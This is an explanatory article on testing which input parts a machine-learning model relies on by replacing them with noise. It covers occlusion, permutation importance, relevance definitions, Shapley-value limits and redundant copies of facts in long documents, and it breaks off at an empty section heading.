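# Testing which parts of an input a model relies on by replacing them with noise

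## What the test does and the terms it uses

A replacement test measures how much a machine-learning model depends on a particular part of its input. The tester overwrites that part with noise or other uninformative content, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. A change in the output suggests that the part mattered to that prediction, and no change suggests that it didn't. However, overwriting the input can itself disrupt the model, and much of the work on these tests is about distinguishing the two causes. The method works on images, text and tabular data, and the tester only needs to be able to run the model, not to access its internals.

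An image classifier receives a photograph and returns a probability, or score, for each class on a fixed list. To find out whether the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck contributes to the truck score, the tester fills a box over the bumper with random pixel values, leaves every other pixel unchanged and compares the new score with the original. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made this comparison on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using blur instead of random pixels. The original truck score was 0.717. Another explanation method had highlighted the bumper, but obscuring it raised the score to 0.850, so the bumper was not responsible for the original score on this photograph. Obscuring a box that they placed with their own method, which had highlighted the upper half of the truck, cut the score substantially.

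Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind the test to the method of difference, described by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. If two cases differ in only one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance is part of the explanation. A replacement test creates the second case by altering part of the original input. The two cases rarely differ in only one way, because blurring a car's bumper, for example, removes the bumper but also adds an unusual smear.

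### Notation

The model is $f$, and its input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ parts. An *input part* is any component, or group of components, that the tester treats as a unit, such as a pixel region, a word, a document, or a table column. The *kept set* $S$ contains the parts that stay at their original values, written $x_S$. The tester replaces all the other parts, which form the set $\bar S$.

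New content for the replaced parts, $\tilde x_{\bar S}$, comes from a *replacement distribution* $q$, the probability distribution from which the tester draws. Pixel noise is one such distribution, often with a separate bell-curve draw for every pixel. A plain grey fill also fits the definition, as a distribution with a single possible value. The *output change* is the difference between the output on the original input and the output on the altered one, averaged over draws:

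$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q}\left[\, f(x) - f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S}) \,\right]$$

For a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the score of one class, most often the class the model predicted for the original input. A positive difference means that the score fell when noise replaced part of the input. For the truck's bumper, the difference is 0.717 − 0.850 = −0.133, so the score rose.

Signed differences can cancel. If half the draws raise the score by 0.3 and the other half lower it by 0.3, the average change is zero even though the output depends on the replaced part. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by averaging half the squared difference. This quantity has one term for the shift in the average output and another for the variance of the output across draws, so it is zero only when almost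 every draw leaves the output unchanged.

*Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output depends on a part of the input, relative to a stated replacement distribution. A model can show strong reliance on a car's bumper when noise replaces it and none when the replacement happens to resemble a bumper, so a reliance figure is incomplete without its replacement distribution.

### The two arms

A claim about what a model uses normally means that some parts of the input matter and the rest do not. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) find that existing ways of scoring explanations rely on both ideas. The prediction should change a lot when the most important parts are removed and little when the unimportant ones are.

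The test needs two runs. In the first, the tester keeps the supposedly relevant parts of the input and replaces everything else with noise. The output should stay the same, and *sufficiency* is how close it stays to the original output. In the second, the tester replaces the supposedly relevant parts and keeps the rest. The output should change, and *comprehensiveness* is how far it drops.

Both words have a precise form in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind a decision. With $m$ for the probability of the predicted class and $r$ for the highlighted words, its formulas are

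$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both drops in probability, so a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words suffice. The benchmark deletes words, which is a limiting case of replacing them. For one classifier of film reviews, the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. A random ranking gave 0.058 and 0.330, meaning that deleting random words barely lowered the probability, while keeping only random words lowered it much more.

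Either arm alone is easy to pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and somebody claims that the classifier relies on the left one. If the tester keeps the left dog and replaces everything else with noise, the answer is still "dog", so the claim passes the first arm. But if the tester replaces only the left dog, the answer is still "dog", because the right dog is enough by itself. Without the second arm, the tester would have reported a reliance that the model does not have. It is just as common for a claim to pass only the second arm. For example, replacing a car's wheels with noise may sharply lower the score for "car", but the wheels alone, surrounded by noise, may not be enough to produce that answer.

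Each arm is a control for the other. Very faint noise changes no output wherever the tester puts it, so an unchanged output in the first arm is meaningful only if the same noise changes the output when applied to the relevant parts. Strong noise may change the output wherever it is applied, so a drop in the second arm is little evidence that the model relies on those parts unless the same noise has no effect on the irrelevant ones.

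A claim that the whole input is relevant can pass both arms of the test, even though it is worthless. The first arm has nothing to replace, so the output change is zero, as Macdonald and colleagues point out. The second arm replaces everything, which normally changes the output. Methods that search for relevant parts therefore penalize or limit the number of parts they select. Fong and Vedaldi add a penalty for the area of the image that they delete or keep, and Hsieh and colleagues cap the number of parts at a fixed K. The formal definition of a relevant set, in the next section, includes the same requirement.

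### Marginal and conditional replacement

When new content comes from real data, the tester has to decide whether it should fit its surroundings. *Marginal replacement* draws the new content from the part's overall distribution and ignores the parts that stay. In a table of patients, the new entry for "pregnant" comes from any patient at all, so a man's record may come back as pregnant. *Conditional replacement* draws from the part's distribution given the kept parts: the new entry comes only from patients who resemble this one, and a man stays not pregnant. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, the average output on the altered input is

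$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \ \text{(marginal)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] \ \text{(conditional)},$$

where the capital $X$ stands for an input drawn at random from the data. If the replaced parts are statistically independent of the kept ones, the two formulas give the same number. Otherwise they can differ a great deal, and which to prefer is a matter of dispute. Conditional replacement is also harder to carry out, since the tester must first estimate how the parts depend on each other.

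The pregnancy example comes from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), which uses it to show that marginal replacement can produce unrealistic inputs. The *data manifold* is the region of input space that contains realistic inputs. For instance, only a minute share of all possible grids of coloured pixels look like photographs. An *off-manifold input* is an altered input unlike anything in the training data, such as the record of a pregnant man or a street scene with a rectangle of static in it, so the model must extrapolate. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) questions whether images filled with noise or a background colour are close enough to the training data for the model's response to mean much. A later section covers the false conclusions that can follow.

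### Where the test comes from

Two lines of work arrived at the test separately, one through tables of data and the other through images.

The best-known version for tables dates from 2001, when the statistician Breiman, in *Random Forests*, wanted to see which variables his models were using. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, so for every tree there are some "out-of-bag" cases that it has never met. Breiman took one variable, shuffled its values among a tree's out-of-bag cases and ran those cases down the tree. He repeated this for all trees and all variables, counted the votes and reported the percentage by which the misclassification rate rose. This is *permutation importance*. Hooker and Mentch write it for any model as

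$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\left(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\right) - L\left(y_i, f(x_i)\right) \right],$$

where $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is), $y_i$ is the correct answer for row $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is that row after a shuffle of column $j$.

Shuffling turns a column into noise by moving its values to the wrong rows. The column then gives no information about the answer, but its overall distribution is unchanged because it contains the same values. This is marginal replacement, as defined above.

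One of Breiman's data sets recorded how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the forest had to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone then got 4.3% of test cases wrong, about the same as a forest trained on all 16. In a data set on diabetes, variable 8 ranked second in importance, but adding it to a forest that already had the top variable lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. Breiman attributed this to the two variables carrying some of the same information. If two columns are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though the forest needs only one of them. The test therefore measures what a particular trained model relies on, which can be quite different from what the task requires.

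Later work changed the measurement. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, Breiman and Adele Cutler gave up the misclassification rate in 2003 because they considered it too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of Breiman's difference. Their *model reliance* is the expected loss with the variable scrambled divided by the expected loss without scrambling, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles. The ratio falls below 1 when scrambling helps, for example because a model treats a variable as a good sign when it is in fact a bad one. The paper also cites work from 1997 onwards that added noise to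 the inputs of neural networks for the same purpose, so the general idea is older than Breiman's forests.

Permutation importance measures accuracy over a whole data set, so it needs the correct answers. The truck test doesn't need them, because it compares the model's outputs on a single input before and after part of that input is replaced with noise.

To test whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used 11-by-11 patches of random pixels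 at about 5,000 positions per image. They tracked the activation of single units inside the network, so the "output" in such a test need not be the final answer.

The same paper includes an early version of the test's other arm. Zhou and colleagues removed objects from scene photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt the classification least, and stopped when the classifier misidentified the scene. What remained just before that point was roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. For bedrooms, it included the bed 87% of the time, a wall 28% and a window 21%.

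### Names for the test

Covert and colleagues count 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input, and researchers in different fields have named them independently. Readers are most likely to see the following names.

| Name | What goes in place of the part | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (Breiman); permute-and-predict for the wider family (Hooker and Mentch) | Values of the same column from other rows | Rise in error or loss |
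| Model reliance (Fisher and colleagues) | An independent draw from the same column | Ratio of the two losses |
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | A grey square | Class probability, activity inside the network |
| Deletion game and preservation game (Fong and Vedaldi) | Blur, a constant colour or noise | Class score, one game for each arm |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency (*ERASER*) | Nothing: the words are deleted | Fall in the predicted class's probability |
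| Rate-distortion explanation (Macdonald and colleagues) | Random draws from a reference distribution | Half the squared output change |

"Perturbation test" is looser. It covers all of these and also tests that nudge a value slightly without replacing it.

### The decisions a tester makes

Covert and colleagues reduce every such method to three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. The choices can be combined in any way, but a test must make all three to be fully specified. Running a test from scratch involves a few more decisions, roughly in this order.

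1. State the claim before running anything: which parts should matter, which should not, for which model, and whether for a single input or a whole data set.
2. Divide the input into parts, and settle which of them to replace together.
3. Choose the new content, for example noise, a constant, blur or values from other examples.
4. Decide whether that content should fit the kept parts, which is the choice between marginal and conditional replacement.
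5. Pick the output to watch and the way to measure its change. This includes the number of draws and the size of change that will count as real, ideally judged against what happens when equally large random parts are replaced.
6. Plan how to find out whether the altered inputs are so unnatural that the model is reacting to the replacement itself.
7. Choose the form of the result: a reliance score for every part, or the smallest kept set that preserves the output.

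## Why replacing an irrelevant part should leave the output unchanged

A model ignores some parts of an input if its output stays the same whatever those parts contain. For an input $x$ with kept set $S$, this means that $f(x_S, z) = f(x)$ for every possible content $z$ of the other parts. Anything the tester draws is one of those possible contents, so

$$f(x) - f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S}) = 0$$

on every draw and for every replacement distribution $q$. The output change $\Delta(S)$ is then an average of zeros. It makes no difference whether the new content is static, grey paint or a value from another patient's record, or how unnatural the altered input looks. A model that really ignores the top left corner of a photograph also ignores it when it is full of static.

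### What a change proves

The test is useful because if even one draw of noise changes the output, the model does not ignore the replaced parts. This conclusion needs no statistics, since a model that ignored those parts would give the same output for every draw.

A change in the output shows that the model relies on the replaced part only if the replacement caused the change. The model must therefore return the same output every time for the same input, which a language model that samples its words may not do. The tester must also leave the rest of the input unchanged. This is easy to get wrong with text, because deleting one word shifts the position of every later word.

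When the tester replaces several parts at once, a change in the output shows that the model depends on at least one of them. If the tester switched the same parts one at a time, the output would start at $f(x)$ and end at a different value, so it would have to change at some step, and the model depends on the part switched at that step. This conclusion is fairly weak, because the output may vary with that part only at combinations of values that no real input contains.

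### Why no change proves less

An output change of zero is what an ignored part would produce, but a part that the model uses can produce it too.

One reason is cancellation, which the previous section described for signed differences. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built a clear case of it. They generated 1,000 data points from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

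with each $X$ uniform between −1 and 1, and fitted a boosted-tree model. When $X_3$ is negative, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$, and when $X_3$ is positive, $Y$ rises by 5. They then plotted the model's average prediction for each value of $X_2$, with the other columns varying as they do in the data. The curve was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ hardly mattered. Separate curves for individual data points sloped steeply up or down. In the formula itself, moving $X_2$ from 0 to 1 gives an average change of about zero and an average squared change of 25.

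A milder version appears in data on Boston house prices. On average, the age of the homes had almost no effect on the predicted price, but the prediction rose with age in some districts and fell in others. The districts where it rose tended to have homes with more rooms.

Squaring the differences removes cancellation but doesn't help with rare draws. Suppose that a text classifier changes its answer only when one particular word appears, and the tester replaces a word with random choices from a vocabulary of 50,000. Three hundred draws will miss the trigger more than 99% of the time. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a formula for how much a run of unchanged outputs can rule out. They use it for a slightly different test, which adds a few parts back to a small kept set, but the reasoning holds for any independent draws.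 If the output changes on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of draws, the chance of seeing no change in $N$ draws is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To push that chance down to $\alpha$, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, ruling out a 10% rate of change takes 29 draws, a 1% rate takes 299 and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. No finite number of draws rules out every rate above zero. Estimating the rate takes far more draws. By their other bound, about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

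More draws don't help if the replacement distribution never produces the values that matter. A grey fill tests only one value per pixel. If a classifier responds to a red patch in a region that had no red to begin with, painting the region grey won't change the output, however many times the test is repeated. An unchanged output shows at most that the model rarely responds to the kind of content that $q$ supplies.

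### Relevance with a probability attached

A workable definition of relevance therefore has to mention both the replacement distribution and a tolerance. The one by Macdonald and colleagues does. They fix the input on $S$, randomise everything outside it, and call the resulting random input the *obfuscation* of $x$. The *expected distortion* is the mean squared output change:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q}\left[\left(f(x) - f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S})\right)^2\right].$$

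(Their version has a factor of ½ in front, which only halves every distortion below.) The name comes from the theory of lossy compression. The kept set acts as a compressed description of the input, and the distortion measures how much the compression changes the model's output. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the best description is the smallest $S$ with $D(S) \le \epsilon$. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the idea to other measures of distortion and lets the parts be components of another representation of the input instead of pixels.

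For a classifier with a yes-or-no output there is a more direct definition. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call $S$ a *δ-relevant set* if

$$P\left(f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S}) = f(x)\right) \ge \delta,$$

that is, if the classification survives with probability at least $\delta$ when everything outside $S$ is random. They draw each random bit uniformly.

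For outputs of 0 and 1 the two definitions agree. The difference $f(x) - f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S})$ is 0 when the classification survives and either 1 or −1 when it flips, so its square is 0 or 1. The average of the square is the probability of a flip:

$$D(S) = 1 - P(\text{survival}).$$

A set is therefore δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most $1-\delta$.

This does not hold for graded scores. A distortion of 0.01 can mean that the score moves by 0.1 on every draw, or by 1 on one draw in a hundred. A score can also fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it. A tester should therefore count the draws that keep the predicted class if the decision matters, and report the distortion if the score matters.

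Setting $\delta = 1$ with uniform bits requires that no replacement changes the answer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set that meets this requirement a *sufficient reason* and describe the common criticism that such sets are often too large to be informative. A single combination of replacement pixels that changes the answer disqualifies a set, even if every other combination leaves the answer unchanged. A $\delta$ slightly below 1 allows such exceptions. Because the whole input always qualifies, the aim is to find a small set that reaches a given $\delta$. Finding the smallest one is computationally very hard, as the next section discusses.

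### A three-bit example

Take a model with three bits as input:

$$f(x) = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3.$$

The function returns 1 if the first two bits are both 1, or if the third bit is 1. It is a small neural network. With the standard activation function $\varrho(t) = \max(0, t)$, it equals $1 - \varrho\left(1 - x_3 - \varrho(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\right)$. Wäldchen and colleagues draw a similar function in the same way.

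The original input is $(1, 1, 0)$, so the output is 1. Each replaced bit becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table lists every possible set of kept bits.

| Kept set | When the output is still 1 | Probability of survival | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | Always | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | Always | 1 | 0 |
| {1} | $x_2$ or $x_3$ is 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| {2} | $x_1$ or $x_3$ is 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
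| Nothing | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1, or $x_3$ is | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| {1, 3} | $x_2$ is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | $x_1$ is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3} | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The set {1, 2} is 1-relevant at $(1, 1, 0)$ because, with the first two bits fixed, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_3$. So $x_3$ is fully replaceable at this input. But the function does depend on $x_3$ when the first two bits are $(1, 0)$, since the output is 0 at $(1, 0, 0)$ and 1 at $(1, 0, 1)$. A tester who replaced $x_3$ only at $(1, 1, 0)$ would see no change and could wrongly conclude that the model does not depend on $x_3$ at any input.

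Keeping more of the input can also make the output less likely to survive. With nothing kept, the output survives 5/8 of the time, but with $x_3$ kept it survives only 1/4 of the time. Keeping $x_3$ at its original value of 0 rules out one of the two ways to get an output of 1, and the other depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are random. Bassan and colleagues prove that the survival probability at a single input does not, in general, rise as the kept set grows. Jin and colleagues show the same thing in a large image classifier. The classifier recognized a loggerhead sea turtle from a small kept set picked out by LIME, but restoring just three more regions of the original photograph changed the answer to "coral reef". Such a drop therefore doesn't mean that the test has gone wrong.

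### One input and a whole population

Averaging over all eight inputs of the three-bit model nearly reverses the ranking. Suppose a tester picks a random input, keeps only $x_3$, randomises the other two bits and checks whether the output stays the same. If $x_3$ is 1, it always does. If $x_3$ is 0, the output is 1 with probability 1/4 before and after randomising, so it matches with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 5/8$. The average is 13/16. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead gives only 5/8, because unless both are 1, the output depends entirely on the randomised third bit.

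So, over the population, keeping only $x_3$ preserves the output more often than keeping the other two bits, although at $(1, 1, 0)$ it is the only bit that can be replaced without ever changing the output. Replacing one bit at a time gives a similar ranking. A random draw for $x_3$ changes the output 3/8 of the time, compared with 1/8 for either of the others.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A person who wants to know why the model rejected their loan application needs the figure for a single input, while an engineer deciding which sensor to keep in repair needs the population figure. The single-input figure can fall when the kept set grows, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the average survival probability never does. Here the average rises from 17/32 with nothing kept to 13/16 when $x_3$ is kept.

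Claims that a part is irrelevant at a single input $x$ also differ in the range of inputs they cover. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between a function that never varies with the part, one that does not vary with it in some neighbourhood of $x$, and one whose slope with respect to the part is zero at $x$. For smooth functions, each property implies the next, but not the other way round. For example, $t^2$ has zero slope at $t = 0$ but changes with any step away from 0. A replacement test covers a wider range of inputs than a slope because the replacement values can be far from the original, but it tests only inputs that share the kept parts.

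### Dependence of the function and use on real data

The statements so far concern the model as a mathematical function. People who ask whether a part is important often mean something else, and Raskutti and colleagues separate the possible meanings. In a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan, the column for sex could be irrelevant because:

- overwriting it never changes the model's output (functional);
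- it has no statistical association with repayment, either by itself or once the other columns are known (statistical);
- the best model without the column is as accurate as the best model with it (predictive);
- altering it in the world would not alter whether people repay (causal).

A replacement test on a trained model directly tests only whether a part is irrelevant in the functional sense, meaning that changing it doesn't change the output. In algorithmic fairness, for example, a common standard called demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of sex. A model that never receives sex as an input passes any replacement test on it but can still violate the standard, because occupation or shopping habits may carry much of the same information.

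The opposite mismatch also occurs, with a model that depends on a column as a function but makes no use of it on real data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) has an example in which the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. Let the second column be an exact copy of the first and the target $Y$ be unrelated to both, with every variance equal to 1. On real rows the prediction is always 0, which is the best available guess, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the columns, and the error becomes

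$$\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(\tilde x_1) + \text{Var}(x_2) = 3.$$

The permutation importance of $x_1$ is therefore 2, though $x_1$ never affected a prediction on a real row. The change proves that the function depends on $x_1$, but only at inputs where the two columns differ, and the data contain no such inputs. A later section discusses whether a replacement should preserve such correlations.

*Suppressor variables* are a harder case. They have no statistical association with the target but still help the model, usually because they let it subtract a disturbance from another input. Suppose a camera reading is the quantity of interest plus the effect of the room's lighting, and a second sensor measures only the lighting. The best prediction is the first reading minus the second. The lighting sensor by itself gives no information about the quantity of interest, but replacing its reading with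 noise makes the prediction worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and several gradient-based methods among those that give importance to suppressors, and treats this as a flaw. That objection is fair if the user wants to find inputs associated with the target, but if the user wants to know what the model relies on, the test is correct, since the model does rely on the lighting sensor.

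A finding of no reliance likewise applies only to the model tested, and the column may still be informative. According to the *Guide*, a model may ignore an informative column because the model fits the data poorly or because the loss function does not reward learning the connection. Even two equally accurate models can rely on different columns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when columns are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

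### What attribution scores leave out

Many tools give each part a score without showing how the model responded to particular altered inputs. The best known is SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the parts of the input to the kept set one at a time in random order, and a part's score is the average change in the expected output when that part is added.

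In the three-bit example at $(1, 1, 0)$, $x_3$ shifts the expected output by −3/8 if it joins first, by −1/4 if it joins second and by 0 if it joins last. Its score is the average of the three, −5/24, and the other two bits get 7/24 each. So a bit can have a nonzero score even when the model can do without it at this input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether there are Boolean functions for which irrelevant parts get nonzero scores or relevant parts get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that earlier work had found functions with such problems among those with up to four variables. In the worst cases, an irrelevant part has the largest score. "Irrelevant" here means that no minimal sufficient reason includes the part, which is true of $x_3$. The score of −5/24 is calculated correctly, because learning that $x_3$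 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely while the other bits are unknown, but it does not predict what happens when $x_3$ changes.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scoring methods cannot avoid this mistake if they are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on $x$ and its average output over a reference distribution. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one.

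A model whose input has only one part shows the problem. Let $t$ lie between 0 and 1, with a uniform reference distribution and an original value of ½. Completeness requires the score to be $f(½) - \mathbb{E}[f(t)]$. The models $f(t) = t$, $f(t) = 1 - t$ and $f(t) = ½$ all return ½ at the original input and average ½ over the reference distribution, so all three get a score of 0. Yet raising $t$ raises the output of the first model, lowers the output of the second and leaves the third unchanged, so the score can't be used to predict the effect of raising $t$.

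The general argument uses the same freedom. If we keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away, we can shift the reference average enough to give the score any value. This requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently in different regions, which neural networks easily are, and a reference distribution that puts some probability away from the input. Under these assumptions, a rule that infers nearby behaviour from the scores can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. The theorems apply to questions such as whether the output will rise or fall, whether the model relies on a spurious part, and which change would reverse a decision.

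The theorems concern the worst case. They show that the score alone is not enough to rule out that SHAP is misleading people about a trained network, not that it misleads them about every one. If the model is known to be linear, the problem disappears, because the score is the model's weight times the distance from the average, and dividing by that distance gives the weight. The plain gradient also avoids the problem, because it is not complete. In the one-part example it is 1, −1 and 0 for the three models, which distinguishes them, though a gradient only describes how a model behaves very close to the input.

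Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely, then running the model on the changed inputs that the question concerns. At $t = 0.6$ the three models return 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so one query answers a question that no complete score could. The query measures the relevant behaviour directly, while the score mixes it with the model's behaviour on other inputs.

A replacement test consists of such queries, but careless averaging can lose their advantage. If the tester replaces $t$ with uniform noise, the average signed output change is $f(½) - \mathbb{E}[f(t)]$, which is again zero for the rising, falling and constant models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The mean squared change is 1/12 for the rising and falling models and 0 for the constant one, so it shows whether the output depends on $t$ but not in which direction. To recover the direction, the tester has to record each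 replacement value with the output it produced.

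## Choosing which parts to replace, alone and together

A replacement test can only find reliance on the units that the tester replaces. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise in a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's answer, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. A tester who replaced pixels one at a time could conclude that the classifier uses no part of the photograph. Noise in a 40-by-40 square is more likely to change the answer, but if the square covers both a dog's ear and its collar, the change doesn't show which of them mattered.

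Large units can also contain effects that cancel. In the review sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful", the first half raises the positive score and the second lowers it, so replacing the whole sentence may leave the score unchanged. Replacing single words would reveal both effects. But words are too small when the claim concerns a fact that takes a sentence to state. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used words as units for film reviews, but sentences for questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used whole instruction blocks, retrieved passages and turns of dialogue as units for language models with long prompts.

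The obvious unit to replace in a table is a column, but one quantity may occupy several columns. If five yes-or-no columns record which region a customer lives in, replacing only one can produce a customer who lives in two regions or in none. The tester should replace all five together and take the new values from a single other row.

Testers can save time by replacing whole paragraphs first, then testing individual sentences only in the paragraphs whose replacement changed the output. This shortcut fails when two paragraphs state the same fact, because replacing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so the tester discards both.

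### Redundancy and interaction

The smallest example of this failure has two bits. The function $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. At the input $(1, 1)$, replacing either bit alone has no effect because the other is still 1. But if the tester replaces both with uniform random bits, the output becomes 0 a quarter of the time, when both draws are 0.

XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one bit is 1, causes a different error. At $(1, 1)$ it returns 0. Replacing either bit alone changes the output half the time, so a tester who replaces one bit at a time finds that both matter. Keeping one bit at a time misses both, because the output then stays 0 half the time, exactly as often as when both bits are replaced. The effects of replacing each bit separately also sum to 1, even though replacing both changes the output only half the time.

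Two parts *interact* when the effect of replacing one depends on the content of the other. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the sentence negative. Methods that score each word separately therefore give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. In a picture that a model described as a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found that the dog and the ball together contributed more to the description than the sum of their separate contributions. Different patches of the dog contributed less than the sum of theirs, because they were partly redundant.

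Inputs can be redundant because of the data as well as the model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the sign of a covariance term to distinguish synergistic from redundant interactions among correlated inputs, and it counts inputs as redundant when they share information. The two bits in the OR example can be statistically independent and still be redundant at $(1, 1)$, so you can't find every case of redundancy from correlations alone.

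### Copies of the same fact

Long documents often state the same fact more than once, so a question about one of them can behave like the OR function. One question in a benchmark of long PDFs asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in both on page 34. If only the first chart is covered, a model could still get the answer from the other three copies.

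Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often such copies mislead a test. They gave four models six pages at a time and covered facts with grey boxes, or with a placeholder for the model that read only text. When the pages contained another copy of a fact, covering only the location the benchmark lists as its source left 76–94% of the correct answers intact. Covering every known copy left only 20–53%, so testing the single location missed the dependence for 41–56% of the correct answers. Covering an equal area at random places changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the result. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and some answers survived because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

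Which parts to replace depends on what the tester wants to know. When a fact appears in several places in the input, replacing one copy with noise shows whether the answer depends on that copy, and replacing every copy shows whether it depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of replacements shows which copy the model read.

To cover every copy of a fact, the tester has to find them, but searching for the text of the answer finds too much because a figure such as "41%" recurs with unrelated meanings. When Yuan and colleagues masked every block that contained the key text, they covered three times as much area as when they masked only the blocks that a vision-language model classified as stating the same fact. Masking without this check also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of control questions, whose facts had no known copies, compared with 3.3%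 with the check. Masking with the check missed some copies but had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated ones.

A language model may also have memorized the information in a passage, so replacing the passage doesn't always remove the model's access to it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines whether deleting a passage helps to identify where a claim in an answer came from. It uses AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The drop in the answer's likelihood after deleting one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, scored 0.507 on one of those models. According to the paper, the scores are low because the model can produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so the drop is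 small whichever source it used.

Sengupta and colleagues propose a score, RISE, that deliberately gives no credit for repetition. For a unit $C_i$ it starts from

$$I(C_i; \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i}),$$

the information that the unit gives about the model's output $\hat T$ beyond what the rest of the context $C_{\setminus i}$ already gives. Repeating an instruction five times then doesn't make it look five times as important. However, the paper also proves that two exact duplicates both score zero. RISE therefore has the same blind spot as replacing one bit of the OR function. In a test with 30 examples on GPT-2, an old and small language model, Sengupta and colleagues got the same average score for overlapping passages from RISE as from deleting one unit at a time. To detect reliance on a repeated instruction, the tester has to treat all its copies as one unit.

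### When to test a group

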